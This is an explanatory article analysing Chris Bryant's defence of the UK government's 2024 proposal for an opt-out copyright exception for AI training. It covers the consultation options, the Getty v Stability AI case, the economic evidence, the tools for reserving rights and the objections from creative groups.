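# Chris Bryant's defence of the UK's 2024 consultation on copyright and AI

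## The consultation and Bryant's part in it

On 17 December 2024 the UK government opened a consultation on whether companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) should be free to train their systems on books, songs, pictures and other copyright works without asking permission. The government preferred to let developers use any work to which they had lawful access, unless the copyright owner had said they could not. Chris Bryant, a Labour MP who was then minister for both the creative industries and data, presented the plan to the House of Commons the next day and defended it in Parliament until mid-2025. In March 2026 the government announced in its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that this arrangement was "no longer the government's preferred way forward".

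### Training, copying and the law in 2024

Copyright gives its owner control over certain acts, the most basic of which is copying. An AI model learns from examples by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers, called weights. Developers have to assemble those examples before training can start. In the UK Government's March 2026 report, officials traced where copies arise throughout this process.

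Somebody first gathers the material, often with software that crawls the web. Common Crawl, for instance, scrapes billions of websites and stores the pages for others to use. The developer then downloads a dataset, which creates a local copy of each work in it. Preparing the data creates more copies, as the developer removes duplicates, breaks text into small units that numbers can represent, and may compress images. A compressed image still counts as a copy in UK law if it keeps the original's creative expression. Training may create further copies.

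Whether the finished model contains copies is a separate, disputed question. Google told the government that generative models store "learned relationships" and are not databases, while the Publishers Association cited evidence that one model had repeated parts of a Harry Potter book word for word. The consultation's proposals on training dealt mainly with the copies that developers make to train a model.

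This activity is usually called text and data mining, which means copying large amounts of material so that software can analyse it, and includes gathering data to train AI models. Anyone who does it in the UK needs either a licence from the rights holder or a copyright exception, which is a rule that allows a particular use of copyright works without the owner's permission. Exceptions already cover quotation and news reporting, among other things.

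In 2024 UK law had a single, narrow exception for text and data mining. Section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* allows a person with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational analysis solely for non-commercial research, so it does not cover a company training a commercial product. The copy must carry an acknowledgement unless that is impracticable, and the researcher may not pass it on or use it for anything else without the owner's authorisation. Contract terms cannot override the exception, so a university linguist may mine a journal archive to which the library subscribes even if the publisher forbids it.

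Some developers have also relied on section 28A, an exception for temporary copies, though it too has conditions. The largest firms told the government that they train their general-purpose models outside the UK, usually in the United States. Copyright is territorial, so copying is subject to the law of the country where it happens.

The UK Government accepted in its consultation paper, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), that copying works to train AI models requires a licence unless an exception applies. It also described the application of the law to training as "disputed". In *UK Government consultation on copyright and AI* (2024), the law firm Mishcon de Reya expected rights holders to reply that the law was clear and that ministers had simply made a policy choice to write a new exception.

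### Two earlier attempts

The Conservative government that lost office in July 2024 had already tried to settle the matter twice. The UK Government's press release *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, of 28 June 2022, announced an exception that would let anyone with lawful access to a work mine it without further permission, for commercial purposes as well as research. Rights holders would still have been able to charge for access, but not to charge extra for mining or to opt out.

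The creative industries objected strongly. On 1 February 2023 the science minister, George Freeman, who had praised the plan in the press release, told MPs that "we will not be proceeding with the proposals". He conceded that the government should have found out how strongly people felt before announcing anything. That May, in a written parliamentary answer titled *Copyright*, Freeman (2023) instead promised a code of practice by the summer.

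The Intellectual Property Office, the government body responsible for copyright, set up a working group of technology firms, creative businesses and researchers, which first met on 5 June 2023. The aim, according to the UK Government's *The government's code of practice on copyright and AI* (2023), was to make licences for data mining more widely available. Companies would sign up voluntarily, and ministers held legislation in reserve in case the talks failed. In February 2024, ministers admitted in the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* that the group would "not be able to agree an effective voluntary code".

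Labour therefore inherited an exception that the creative sector had already seen off once, and a negotiation that had gone nowhere.

### The four options

The new consultation ran for ten weeks, from 17 December 2024 to 25 February 2025. The government promised to assess its proposals against three objectives. The first was to give rights holders control over the use of their works by AI models and enable them to seek payment for it. The second was to give developers easy and lawful access to large volumes of online content. The third was greater transparency, which in this debate mainly means AI developers disclosing which works they trained on and how they obtained them.

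The UK Government's consultation paper contained four options, numbered from zero.

| Option | What the law would allow | The government's view in December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No change | Prolongs legal uncertainty for both sectors |
| 1 | Training only with an express licence, even for firms that train abroad and offer services in the UK | Strengthens rights holders' control, but makes the UK less competitive and could keep some of the most capable models out of the country |
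| 2 | Text and data mining for any purpose, with few or no restrictions | Helps developers, but leaves rights holders without control or payment |
| 3 | Text and data mining for any purpose unless the rights holder has reserved the work, with transparency measures | Preferred, as potentially meeting all three objectives |

Option 1 amounts to an opt-in, under which a developer may use a work only after its rights holder has agreed. Option 3 depends on an opt-out, which the government called rights reservation. A rights holder states that developers may not use a work under the exception, and anyone who wants to train on it then needs a licence.

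Options 1 and 3 differ in practice when a rights holder does nothing. If a photographer had put pictures on an open website without reserving any rights, a developer would have to find the photographer and agree terms under Option 1, but could copy the pictures for training without paying under Option 3. If a newspaper publisher routinely reserved its rights, copying its articles without a licence would infringe copyright under either option. The government expected such publishers to sell licences, and expected the material that developers used for free to be "usually lower value".

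Option 3 also required lawful access to works. This covered works on the open internet and works available by subscription, where the rights holder could include a charge for mining in the subscription price. The government wrote that it "would not introduce an exception without" transparency measures and an easy way to reserve rights.

Much of this came from European law. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive requires member states to let anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, and keep the copies for as long as the mining requires. The permission does not apply where rights holders have expressly reserved their works "in an appropriate manner", which for online content can mean a machine-readable signal. A separate EU exception covers scientific research. The EU deals with transparency in another law, the AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose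 models to publish a summary of their training content, whereas the UK proposed to tie disclosure and the exception together from the start.

The UK Government modelled its preferred option on the EU approach, which it called "a useful precedent". But it conceded that people applied the opt-out inconsistently and that nobody could yet tell how much licensing it had produced.

### Bryant's offices and his interest as an author

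Bryant was unusually placed to speak for the plan because he held two ministerial posts at once from July 2024 to September 2025. He was responsible for the creative industries, arts and tourism in the Department for Culture, Media and Sport, and for data protection and telecoms in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). These departments look after, respectively, the people who feared the exception and those who wanted it. He joked to MPs about wearing his "DSIT hat", a remark recorded in Beyond the Vote's *Speeches by Bryant*, an archive of his contributions in the Commons.

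Feryal Clark, a junior minister in DSIT, was responsible for AI policy, and she and Bryant shared responsibility for the consultation. On the day it opened, they wrote about it to the Commons committee that scrutinises culture policy. Parliament published their *Letter from Sir Chris Bryant MP* in January 2025 (Bryant and Clark, 2025). Bryant became trade minister in September 2025 and has been Northern Ireland Secretary since July 2026.

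Bryant also had a personal stake. Before entering Parliament, he wrote biographies of the Labour politician Stafford Cripps and of Glenda Jackson, the actor who became an MP. In a debate on 23 April 2025, he declared an interest as an author and a member of the Society of Authors, a writers' trade body (Bryant, 2025, *Intellectual Property*). He said newspapers had found his own work in the Library Genesis dataset, a collection of pirated books that Meta, the owner of Facebook, had used. He told MPs that using pirated material to train language models was "patently wrong".

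On its face, Option 3 would not have legalised that use, because a developer who takes books from a pirate library lacks lawful access to them. Bryant's membership of the Society did not persuade it to support his position. It told the government that "the present options and consultation documents are actually creating uncertainty", and that this was directly harming authors trying to sell licences.

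### The statement of 18 December 2024

The day after the consultation opened, Bryant (2024) presented three measures to the Commons in his statement *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. The first was transparency from developers about the works they train on and what their models generate. The second was a new system of rights reservation. The third was a copyright exception, which he justified by the need for legal certainty and for AI training to take place in Britain. He said the exception would apply where rights holders had granted a licence or "otherwise chosen not to reserve their rights". This wording was less precise than the consultation paper's, since a developer with a licence does not need an exception.

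"Those measures are contingent upon each other", he went on, and he called the three a package. This was presumably in part because an exception without rights reservation would be Option 2, which the government had rejected. Rights reservation without transparency would also be hard to enforce, because a rights holder could seldom tell whether a developer had ignored it. Transparency and rights reservation depend much less on the exception. Parliament could require transparency, or promote a standard way of reserving rights, without creating a new exception. During the passage of the data bill (now the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025), members of the House of Lords pressed for copyright duties of their own design on AI developers.

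In his written statement, which appears in the UK Parliament's *AI and Copyright Consultation* (2024), Bryant accepted that the exception and the opt-out would work together only if someone could build "a workable technical system of rights reservation". In the chamber the next day, he went further and promised not to make the changes "unless and until we are confident" of having a practical and effective plan.

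Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of the Commons science and technology committee, noticed the word "plan" and asked Bryant to confirm that if the technology failed, the exception would fail too. Bryant replied that she was "100% right" that there could be no commercial exception without a proper reservation system. Ed Newton-Rex, a former employee of the AI company Stability AI, had written that day that he feared ministers would press ahead without checking whether such a system worked. "We will not", Bryant answered, according to Hansard's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the official record of the debate. In his last substantive reply, also in Hansard, he extended the promise from rights reservation to the whole package, saying the government would not legislate until all three parts "hang together".

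Taken at his word, Bryant had given the creative sector a kind of veto, though the government would exercise it. His opening statement set no test of whether a system was effective beyond ministers' own confidence. Nor would the government design the system. Bryant told the Conservative MP John Cooper that this "has to come from the two sides working out together" how everybody could benefit. Talks between much the same two sides had collapsed ten months earlier. Bryant had also told the House that "the status quo cannot continue", but under his promise it would continue if no workable system appeared.

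Ben Spencer, a Conservative science spokesman, immediately accused the government of having "already picked one side". He asked why it had launched a ten-week consultation just before Christmas on a matter that affected so many livelihoods, and whether Bryant would extend it. "I am not going to extend the consultation", Bryant replied. "We want to crack on with this piece of work." He pointed out that Spencer had complained of delay minutes before asking for an extension, and that the Conservatives' own voluntary scheme had produced nothing. The consultation closed on 25 February 2025, as planned.

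## The copyright exception: legal certainty and AI investment

### The case Bryant made

In arguing for a new exception, Bryant told the Commons on 18 December 2024 that the application of UK copyright law to AI training was "fiercely disputed", and that the dispute hurt both sides. Rights holders struggled to control or get paid for the use of their works. Developers, including British start-ups, complained that legal uncertainty prevented them from training leading models in the UK.

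Bryant did not expect the courts to settle the question in time. Litigation was expensive, judges in different countries might reach different conclusions, and a ruling on one set of facts might give the rest of the sector little guidance. He told Ben Spencer that, without legal clarity in Britain, AI companies in other countries could have scraped all UK content within two or three years. He wanted to "bring all that home", so that developers could work in Britain with legal security, using UK works that they had licensed and paid for.

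He also warned that if the UK required "proactive explicit permission", foreign developers would keep training on UK works overseas but might be unable to offer the resulting models in Britain. That could disadvantage industries across the economy, including the creative industries, and "sweep the rug from underneath British AI developers", many of whom build their products on foreign models.

Legal uncertainty alone does not justify an exception, because Parliament could equally have ended the dispute by requiring a licence for all commercial training, which was more or less Option 1. The case for an exception depends on the economic claim that developers would train in Britain if the law let them copy more freely. A British rule would probably not slow scraping in California, where British copyright law does not apply. Under Option 3, developers would have had to pay only for works whose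 owners had reserved their rights or put them behind a paywall, so the promise of works "licensed and paid for" covered only part of what they would use.

### The reply that the law was already clear

Victoria Collins, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson, answered Bryant in the same debate. She said there was "no uncertainty in existing law" and that commercial organisations had to license the data they used for training. Many rights holders told the government that the law already gave them extensive rights, but that they had difficulty using those rights against companies that did not disclose what they had copied. According to the UK Government, trade bodies for music (UK Music), news (the News Media Association), books (the Publishers Association) and film (the Motion Picture Association) all wanted stronger implementation of existing copyright law. So did the Creators' Rights Alliance,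 which represents creators from several sectors, the Alliance for IP and the British Copyright Council.

In its consultation paper, the government had largely accepted the rule that Collins stated. The UK Intellectual Property Office's *Summary assessment of options*, published with the paper, described the dispute as being about how far the existing exceptions extended and the legal status of models trained abroad.

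The creative sector had the stronger argument on the exceptions. Some developers had relied on the exception for temporary copies, which exists so that web browsers and networks can function. It covers only copies that are transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technological process, and have no economic significance of their own. A company that downloads and stores millions of articles to build a commercial product would have trouble meeting those conditions. The British Copyright Council told the government that the exception plainly did not replace licensing, and by March 2026 the UK Government had concluded that the existing exceptions were not a significant obstacle to licensing. The Alliance for IP still asked for an official notice to confirm the point, presumably because it doubted that developers would interpret the law the same way.

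The law was less clear on models trained abroad. The Publishers Association argued that making a model available in the UK infringed copyright if the model had been trained overseas on works protected by UK copyright. Other rights holders asked for a change in the law so that foreign models would have to comply with UK rules, which suggests they were less sure that the law already covered those models.

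### From "disputed" to "clear"

By the spring of 2025 Bryant had become more careful, and was describing a problem with enforcing the law more than with understanding it. In a debate on 23 April, he told MPs that he was "not reiterating the line about whether or not there is legal certainty", and talked instead about "legal peace of mind". Individual creators had told him that they did not know where they stood. They could see how the picture agency Getty Images might go to court, but not how someone who had posted a few works online for publicity could do the same. He called the UK's system for enforcing copyright robust, but admitted that it was easier to use for people with "lawyers and cash".

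On 3 June Bryant went further and agreed that copyright law was clear. He was asking MPs to reject a Lords amendment to the data bill, and opened the debate by assuring them that the bill would not change a single word of copyright law. When a Labour colleague, Polly Billington, referred to copyright law "that we all now agree is clear", he replied, "The Government's position is clear that copyright law is clear", according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, a website that republishes parliamentary debates.

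Bryant's December and June statements conflict if taken literally, but they are easier to reconcile if copying in the UK is distinguished from copying abroad. A developer who copies a novel onto a server in Manchester needs a licence unless an exception applies, and the government had accepted this from the start. But in June 2025 no British court had ruled on whether a company may offer customers in Manchester a model trained on the same novel in Virginia. Bryant reminded MPs on 3 June that the government had promised to report on how to deal with models trained overseas. He had not drawn this distinction in his December statement, where he described the application of copyright to AI training in general as disputed.

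The later wording also undercut his case for the exception. If the law clearly requires a licence for commercial training in the UK, a new exception would replace that rule rather than clarify it. Developers who stay away may understand the law and dislike it. The UK Government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence: Impact Assessment* (2026), published alongside the March 2026 report, came close to this view. Officials wrote that existing evidence suggested the status quo "effectively prohibits" the training in the UK of foundation models, which are large general-purpose systems that other products build on. They still described some aspects of the law as disputed, and named the same two that officials had identified in 2024.

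### What *Getty Images v Stability AI* decided

The first British ruling on copyright and AI training came five months after Bryant's June speech. Getty had sued Stability AI in January 2023 over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. Getty's main claim would have tested the consultation's central question, whether a company may copy pictures to train a model without a licence. But Getty dropped that claim during the trial. Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette that Getty admitted there was no evidence that Stability had trained or developed the model in the UK. The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, later had the court's order state that she had not ruled on the point, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

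That left a claim of secondary infringement. UK law forbids people to import or deal in an "infringing copy" of a work if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is one. An article made abroad can qualify if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such an article.

On 4 November 2025 the High Court accepted half of this. It held that a trained model could in principle be an "article", even if it was trained abroad, but that it had to contain or reproduce a copy of a work to be an infringing copy. The judge found that training on Getty's pictures had altered Stable Diffusion's weights, but that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted by the technology news site SiliconANGLE, 2025). She added that Getty might be able to bring its training claim in the country where Stability had trained the model. In Britain,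 Getty won only on limited, historic uses of its trade marks.

So the court did not decide whether unlicensed training in the UK infringes copyright. The ruling also does not protect every model trained abroad. The UK Government noted that the outcome might differ if a claimant could show that a particular model contained copies, and that rights holders would find this difficult to prove.

Getty obtained permission to appeal on 16 December 2025. It argues that an object can be an "infringing copy" without containing a copy, and the judge acknowledged that the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software. The case went to the Court of Appeal in 2026. The law firm Pinsent Masons titled its preview of the hearing *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Another firm, Taylor Wessing (2026), noted that a Getty victory might leave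 a gap. Users in the UK can download one version of Stable Diffusion and use another through a website run on servers abroad. Stability arguably imports only the downloadable version, so it might escape liability for the other.

This record supports Bryant's doubts about litigation. The case took almost three years to reach a judgment, and then went to appeal. The Intellectual Property Office had cited typical costs of £250,000 to £1 million per side for intellectual property cases in the High Court, which few illustrators could afford. The court did not rule on the question that mattered most to the consultation, which had been dropped from the case.

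His prediction that courts would disagree has come true only in a loose sense. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, a Munich court held that song lyrics produced by a model showed that it had memorised them, whereas the London judge found no stored pictures in Stable Diffusion, but the two courts considered different models and evidence. In the United States, a federal appeals court ruled on training itself on 29 September 2026. It upheld a finding that Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training a legal research service on material owned by Thomson Reuters, as described in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). That case concerned one specialised product, and dozens of other American cases have raised the question of how far the country's "fair use" defence protects AI developers.

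The litigation gives much less support to Bryant's remedy. Getty's training claim failed because it could not show that the training took place in the UK, and Option 3 would have applied only to copying in the UK. The UK Government expected the exception to leave the rules on importing infringing copies unchanged. If Option 3 had been in force when Getty sued, Getty would probably have faced the same obstacles.

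### Would an exception bring training to Britain?

The case for the exception therefore depended heavily on the claim about investment, for which the government had very little evidence in December 2024. The Intellectual Property Office rated the likely effects of Option 3 as positive, negative, neutral or uncertain. Officials rated the option positive overall and positive for business, but could not put a monetary value on any of the effects. An earlier consultation, in 2021, had produced "almost no quantitative evidence", and officials described most of their evidence on business effects as anecdotal.

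The method's deeper weakness was that it assumed points on which Bryant and his critics disagreed. Officials reasoned that the new exception would lead to economic growth, and the assumptions they listed included that it would make the UK's AI sector more competitive internationally and that rights holders' licensing revenue would not fall. Officials also gave a full set of ratings only to Option 3, so the exercise offered no like-for-like comparison with the alternatives.

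They explained how an exception might produce more paid licensing. If all the main newspapers reserved their rights, a company building a service to answer factual questions would have to buy licences from some of them, because it would have no adequate substitute. A company that wanted pictures of cats and dogs would find millions of unreserved ones and have little reason to pay. On this reasoning, the gains from licensing would go mostly to owners of material that is hard to replace.

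By March 2026 the government had thousands of consultation responses and a legal duty to publish an economic assessment. Officials compared each option with two scenarios in which the UK kept its existing copyright law. In one, developers kept training in countries with permissive copyright law and paid little for works on the open web. In the other, court rulings, foreign legislation or better tools for blocking web crawlers pushed developers towards licensing. The impact assessment again gives no monetary estimate of costs or benefits and, unlike the previous one, does not name a preferred option.

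The AI sector contributed about £12 billion to the economy in 2024 and might contribute between £20 billion and £90 billion in 2030. AI use across the whole economy could add £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030. The creative industries were worth £146 billion in 2024, though £62 billion of that came from software and computer services, a category that includes AI companies. These figures show how much is at stake if policy goes wrong, but they don't measure what a change in copyright law would add or take away.

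The more specific evidence is mixed. Officials knew of no frontier model (one of the most capable systems) trained in a UK data centre. British companies' share of the world's notable AI models fell from about 11% in 2010–14 to about 3% in 2020–24, and to zero in 2025. That fits Bryant's account, and officials thought copyright was probably one of the barriers. But they also pointed to the availability of computing power and the cost of energy, which an exception would not change.

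Surveys suggest that copyright is a fairly minor worry for most businesses. About one in three UK AI start-ups were reportedly considering a move abroad. Over a quarter cited better funding or a larger market, while just over a tenth cited regulation of any kind. In an Office for National Statistics survey, about 1% of businesses said copyright-related legal risks were preventing or delaying their use of AI. The AI sector's contribution to the economy more than doubled between 2023 and 2024 under existing copyright law.

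Supporters of reform could point to American research that found technology and hardware firms spent 5.25% more on research and development in countries with fair use rules than in countries with stricter regimes. This is a correlation, and fair use is more permissive than Option 3. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade body whose members largely want an exception, commissioned a survey of developers and investors which suggested that keeping the existing law would limit future investment.

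The UK Government concluded that an opt-out exception "may not be decisive" in where many firms choose to train. Companies already based abroad might see little reason to move, and large British ones could train overseas too. Small firms that could not easily train abroad were the most likely to benefit, including those that fine-tune existing models by training them further on specialist data. This is a respectable argument for reform, but it is more modest than Bryant's claim to the Commons that the package could enable developers to train "leading models" in the UK.

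Meanwhile, paid licensing had begun to grow without a new exception. Research cited in the impact assessment counted about 14 major deals in 2024 in which the content supplier had a British parent company, all of them with one of four American AI developers. The Independent Publishers Guild told the government that 39% of its members had licensed material to AI companies or were in active talks, though independent record labels reported very few approaches.

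### The AI sector's objection

Bryant's proposal, Option 3, also had critics among the companies it was supposed to attract. Several foundation model developers told the government that an effective opt-out would make the exception of little practical use, because too many copyright owners would opt out. They wanted Option 2, which had no opt-out. OpenAI worried that it would have to check for newly reserved works before each training run, then remove them and retrain. The trade body techUK reported that some of its members regarded Option 3 as the "minimum bar necessary" for the UK to stay competitive. Google supported a modified version of Option 3.

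They had a point about the competition from other countries. Singapore lets companies mine any work they can lawfully access, including for commercial purposes, and copyright owners cannot opt out. Japan also has an exception that can cover AI training, although it excludes uses that would unreasonably harm copyright owners. American developers rely on fair use, whose limits the courts are still working out. Option 3 would have brought the UK roughly into line with the EU, but most of the leading models come from elsewhere.

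If few owners reserved their works, developers would gain plenty of free material, but the results would resemble Option 2, which the government had rejected as unfair to creators. If most owners reserved their works, developers would gain little. Officials acknowledged both possibilities in 2026 and could not say which was more likely. Bryant's "win-win" depended on owners reserving the valuable works and leaving enough of the rest for developers to train on. Some respondents thought this achievable, but the government had no forecast to support it.

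### The risk of losing foreign models

Bryant's warning about an overly strict regime is more convincing, provided it refers to rules on models trained abroad. UK law already required permission for most commercial training in the country, yet foreign companies still sold their models to British customers. They might leave if models trained abroad had to comply with UK copyright law before anyone could offer them in Britain, as Option 1 would have required. An opt-in confined to copying in the UK would not have the same effect.

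The impact assessment treats withdrawal as a real possibility under Option 1. Officials cited Meta's 2024 decision not to release one of its Llama models in the EU, which the company blamed on unpredictable regulation. They also noted that the EU's transparency requirements had not led developers to remove their models, and that there was little evidence on how licensing costs would compare with revenue from British customers. Among think tanks, the Centre for British Progress predicted that a full licensing requirement would seriously damage AI adoption, while the Social Market Foundation expected adoption to continue quickly whatever the UK decided about copyright.

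Ministers chose not to take the risk, and in March 2026 the UK Government proposed to leave copyright law unchanged for AI systems developed abroad. It would let the courts' interpretation in the Getty case stand while it watched what happened in other countries.

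## The opt-out and its rejection by the creative sector

How fair Option 3 was to creators depended on how easily they could reserve their works. The government planned to recognise reservations for online works that software could read. Some respondents asked whether plain words such as "all rights reserved" could count. In its March 2026 report, the government described tools that apply to a whole website, tools that attach a reservation to a single file, and registers where owners can list their works.

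### Reserving a photograph

Suppose a photographer puts a picture of a lighthouse on her own website. A nearby hotel licenses it for its booking page, a newspaper runs it with a travel article, and a stranger copies it to a social media account. She doesn't want anyone to train AI on it without paying her.

The most widely used opt-out tool is robots.txt, a text file at the root of a website. It lists the parts of the site that each crawler (a program that collects web pages) may visit. Compliance is voluntary. The News Media Association told the government that some AI developers disguised their crawlers as human readers or reputable bots, and switched between internet addresses to get round blocks.

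Even if every crawler complied, the photographer's robots.txt file would protect only her own site. She can't edit the hotel's file or the newspaper's. If the hotel admits all crawlers, a developer can collect her lighthouse picture there without coming across her reservation of rights, even though her copyright still covers it.

A creator who blocks crawlers can also lose customers, because search engines use crawlers to find pages. If a company uses the same crawler for its search engine and its AI products, the creator has to accept both uses or refuse both. Bryant acknowledged the problem in April 2025, when he told MPs that creators had written to him saying "I don't want to disappear from the internet". A proposed amendment to the data bill, reproduced by Westminster Brief, would have made companies use separate crawlers for search and training, and ensure that blocking one did not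 make a site harder to find. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, is working on a version of robots.txt that would let owners refuse a type of use instead of naming individual crawlers. In March 2026 its members still disagreed about AI services that look up web pages to answer a question.

The photographer could instead embed her reservation in the picture file as metadata. Adobe told the government that its preferred standard could attach a "do not train" tag that stayed with a work wherever it was published. But the Association of Photographers said that such data "is not robust", that nobody can lock it against later changes, and that platforms frequently strip it from uploaded pictures. The stranger's copy of the lighthouse picture might therefore no longer contain her reservation.

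A central register would come closer to what an artist needs. She would list a picture once, and developers could check their collections against the register, including pictures they had gathered earlier. But they would need software that could recognise a cropped or recoloured copy, and every developer would have to use it. The BPI, which represents record labels, wanted developers to do more of the work of identifying copies themselves, with the recognition software that platforms already use to detect copyright music in uploads.

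Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns for AI companies to license their training data, thought even the best recognition systems came nowhere near solving the problem. He gave the example of a composer whose publisher sells sheet music to a choir. The choir records the piece, and a radio station broadcasts the recording. The composer doesn't control the recording or the broadcast, so has no obvious way to opt either out of AI training.

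The consultation also left open a legal question that better software could not have settled. If a photographer reserved her rights in a photo of a lighthouse on her own site, it was unclear whether that would bind a developer who copied the photo from a hotel's site. The Alliance for IP wanted a reservation to apply "irrespective of when, where and how" the work was copied. Many AI developers wanted it to count only where a crawler could read it at the point of collection, which would leave the hotel's copy available.

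### Bryant's case for building a new tool

Bryant acknowledged that the existing tools were not good enough. The weekend before his statement of 18 December 2024, he had tried to reserve rights online while "pretending to be various musicians and artists", and found it "phenomenally difficult and complicated". He replied "No, there are not" when Victoria Collins asked him for successful examples of an opt-out.

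This was a striking admission from a minister whose preferred option depended on one, especially since the EU had adopted its opt-out in 2019. Bryant argued that the difficulty was a reason to act. He said the AI industry employed "an awful lot of very clever people", and he wanted somebody to get a group of them to work on a simple solution. In April 2025 he agreed with the Labour MP James Frith that no such solution yet existed, but spoke of delivering one "over the next 12 to 18 months".

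On 7 May he told MPs that the technology and culture secretaries would coordinate a taskforce to encourage its development. He wanted all copyright owners to be able to assert their rights "very simply, across all platforms, without any great exertion", according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), a transcript of the debate.

Bryant's promise not to proceed without a workable system gave developers some reason to help build one, since they would otherwise get no exception, but the incentive was weak for companies that could carry on training in the United States. Not everyone in the technology sector agreed that new tools were needed. *AI and Copyright* (2025), a briefing from the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), described opting out with existing tools as a negligible burden on rights holders. That may be true for a newspaper blocking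 crawlers from its own site, but it does not help a photographer whose picture is also on a hotel's website.

### Could an opt-out look like an opt-in?

Bryant disliked the term "opt-out". In the December debate he called the choice between opt-in and opt-out a "false dichotomy", and said that with a proper system of rights reservation, "opt out might look remarkably like opt in". He repeated the claim in May.

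A simple calculation shows when this would be true. In a hypothetical set of a million copyrighted pictures on the open web, the owners of 900,000 object to unlicensed training and the owners of the other 100,000 don't mind. This split is invented, though Newton-Rex said polls generally found that about 90% of creators objected to unlicensed use of their work.

Under an opt-in, developers could use at most 100,000 pictures without paying, and only after their owners had agreed. Under an opt-out, they could use those 100,000 plus any picture whose owner objected but had not effectively reserved it. If *r* is the share of the objectors' pictures that they have effectively reserved, then:

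free pictures = 100,000 + 900,000 × (1 − *r*)

| Share of objectors' pictures effectively reserved | Pictures developers could use free | Number of those whose owners object |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100,000 | 0 |
| 95% | 145,000 | 45,000 (31%) |
| 50% | 550,000 | 450,000 (82%) |
| 10% | 910,000 | 810,000 (89%) |

A picture is effectively reserved only if its owner uses the tool and the tool covers every copy. If owners reserved 80% of the objectors' pictures, but the reservation covered every copy of only half of those, *r* would be 40% and developers could use 640,000 pictures for free.

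Bryant's claim holds only if nearly every objector successfully reserves their rights. Even if 95% of them did, almost a third of the pictures developers would be free to use would belong to people who did not want developers to have them. Newton-Rex expected far lower take-up. He said that fewer than 10% of eligible people generally opt out, citing one of the few generative AI opt-out schemes to have published figures. One company's scheme is weak evidence for how people would use a simple national system, but it suggests that Bryant could not assume high take-up.

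In the top row, AI developers get a tenth of the pictures, which illustrates their complaint that an effective opt-out would leave them little. In the bottom row they get plenty, mostly because people who object have not said so in the right way.

Bryant's argument is stronger for the forum posts, product descriptions and holiday snaps that make up much of the web. Their owners may not care about AI training, or may be impossible for a developer to trace. If such people owned half of a million pictures, a perfect reservation tool would still leave developers with 500,000, and developers wouldn't have to ask half a million owners for permission. The exception could then be useful without overriding many people's wishes. But that depends on how much of the valuable material belongs to people who don't mind, and Bryant offered no estimate. Beyond the Vote records his point that a lot of material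 is not in copyright, but developers need no exception to copy that.

### Objections of principle

Some creative groups would have opposed Option 3 even with a perfect tool for opting out. UK Music, which represents the music industry, told the government that an opt-out "undermines the permission-based principle of copyright: consent must be obtained, never assumed". *‘Unsustainable status quo’* (Maher, 2025) reports another response that compared the plan to letting burglars in unless the householder had put up a sign forbidding them.

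The Creative Rights in AI Coalition's *Copyright and AI Mythbuster* (2025) rejected the idea that creators' rights had to be balanced against AI innovation. The Coalition called the opt-out "unworkable and regressive" and said it would benefit only a few dominant technology firms. It argued that strong copyright law helps generative AI develop.

Newton-Rex objected mainly that generative AI competes with the people whose work it learns from. He argued that developers pay for staff and computer chips and should pay for training data too. More than 40,000 people signed a statement he organised describing unlicensed training as a major and unjust threat to creators' livelihoods. He wanted the government to enforce the existing licensing requirement, and said that some AI companies already licensed all their training data.

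Frith made the argument in legal terms in April 2025. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, prohibits making authors' rights depend on any formality, and he regarded having to opt out as one. Complete Music Update's *Chris Bryant tells MPs he’s “determined” to make AI and copyright compromise* (2025) reported Bryant's reply that the UK's framework for enforcing copyright met its Berne obligations. His reply addressed current law but not the proposed opt-out, which was the subject of Frith's complaint.

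The objection that an opt-out exception would breach international treaties is arguable but not decisive. The treaties allow exceptions to copyright in "certain special cases", as long as they do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work or unreasonably harm the rights holder. The EU already has an opt-out exception, but the Publishers Association reported that UK academic publishers earned £335 million from commercial licences for text and data mining in 2021. An exception that let customers stop paying for some of those licences could well conflict with normal exploitation, although publishers who reserved their works could have continued to charge.

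### Objections of practice

The Creators' Rights Alliance called opting out "significantly burdensome" for individuals and "impossible" for large volumes of work. The Motion Picture Association objected that the burden would fall on rights holders, some of whom lacked the resources to handle it. Respondents also asked what would happen if one co-author of a song opted out and the other did not.

Newton-Rex also objected that a developer might keep using a model for years after the owner of a work in its training data had opted out, and might use that model to generate artificial training data for the next one. He wanted developers to retire such models. He acknowledged that this would require a huge amount of retraining, and took that as further evidence against an opt-out.

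Several groups thought copyright owners would lose income as well as control. UK Music predicted losses of millions of pounds in potential licensing revenue. The British Copyright Council's *BCC Copyright and AI Submission* said the exception "in effect, equates to free access to UK copyright works", and so would not promote licensing in the way ministers hoped. The Publishers Association cited a report that AI developers spent only 0.1% of their budgets on licences, and expected them to spend more if copyright became easier to enforce. The Society of Authors thought the consultation itself was unsettling the market.

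Bryant accepted many of the practical objections and offered a technical remedy. This could not have satisfied UK Music or the Coalition, because even a simple opt-out tool would let developers treat silence as consent. He seems to have underestimated how much of the opposition rested on this objection.

### The campaigns of early 2025

The opposition was public well before the consultation closed. In a debate on 27 January, the Scottish National Party MP Pete Wishart told Bryant that he had "united every creative sector in opposition to his plans to water down copyright". Sir Paul McCartney had criticised the plans the day before. Bryant denied that any eventual legislation would weaken copyright, and said McCartney was welcome to come in and discuss it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Creative Industries* (2025).

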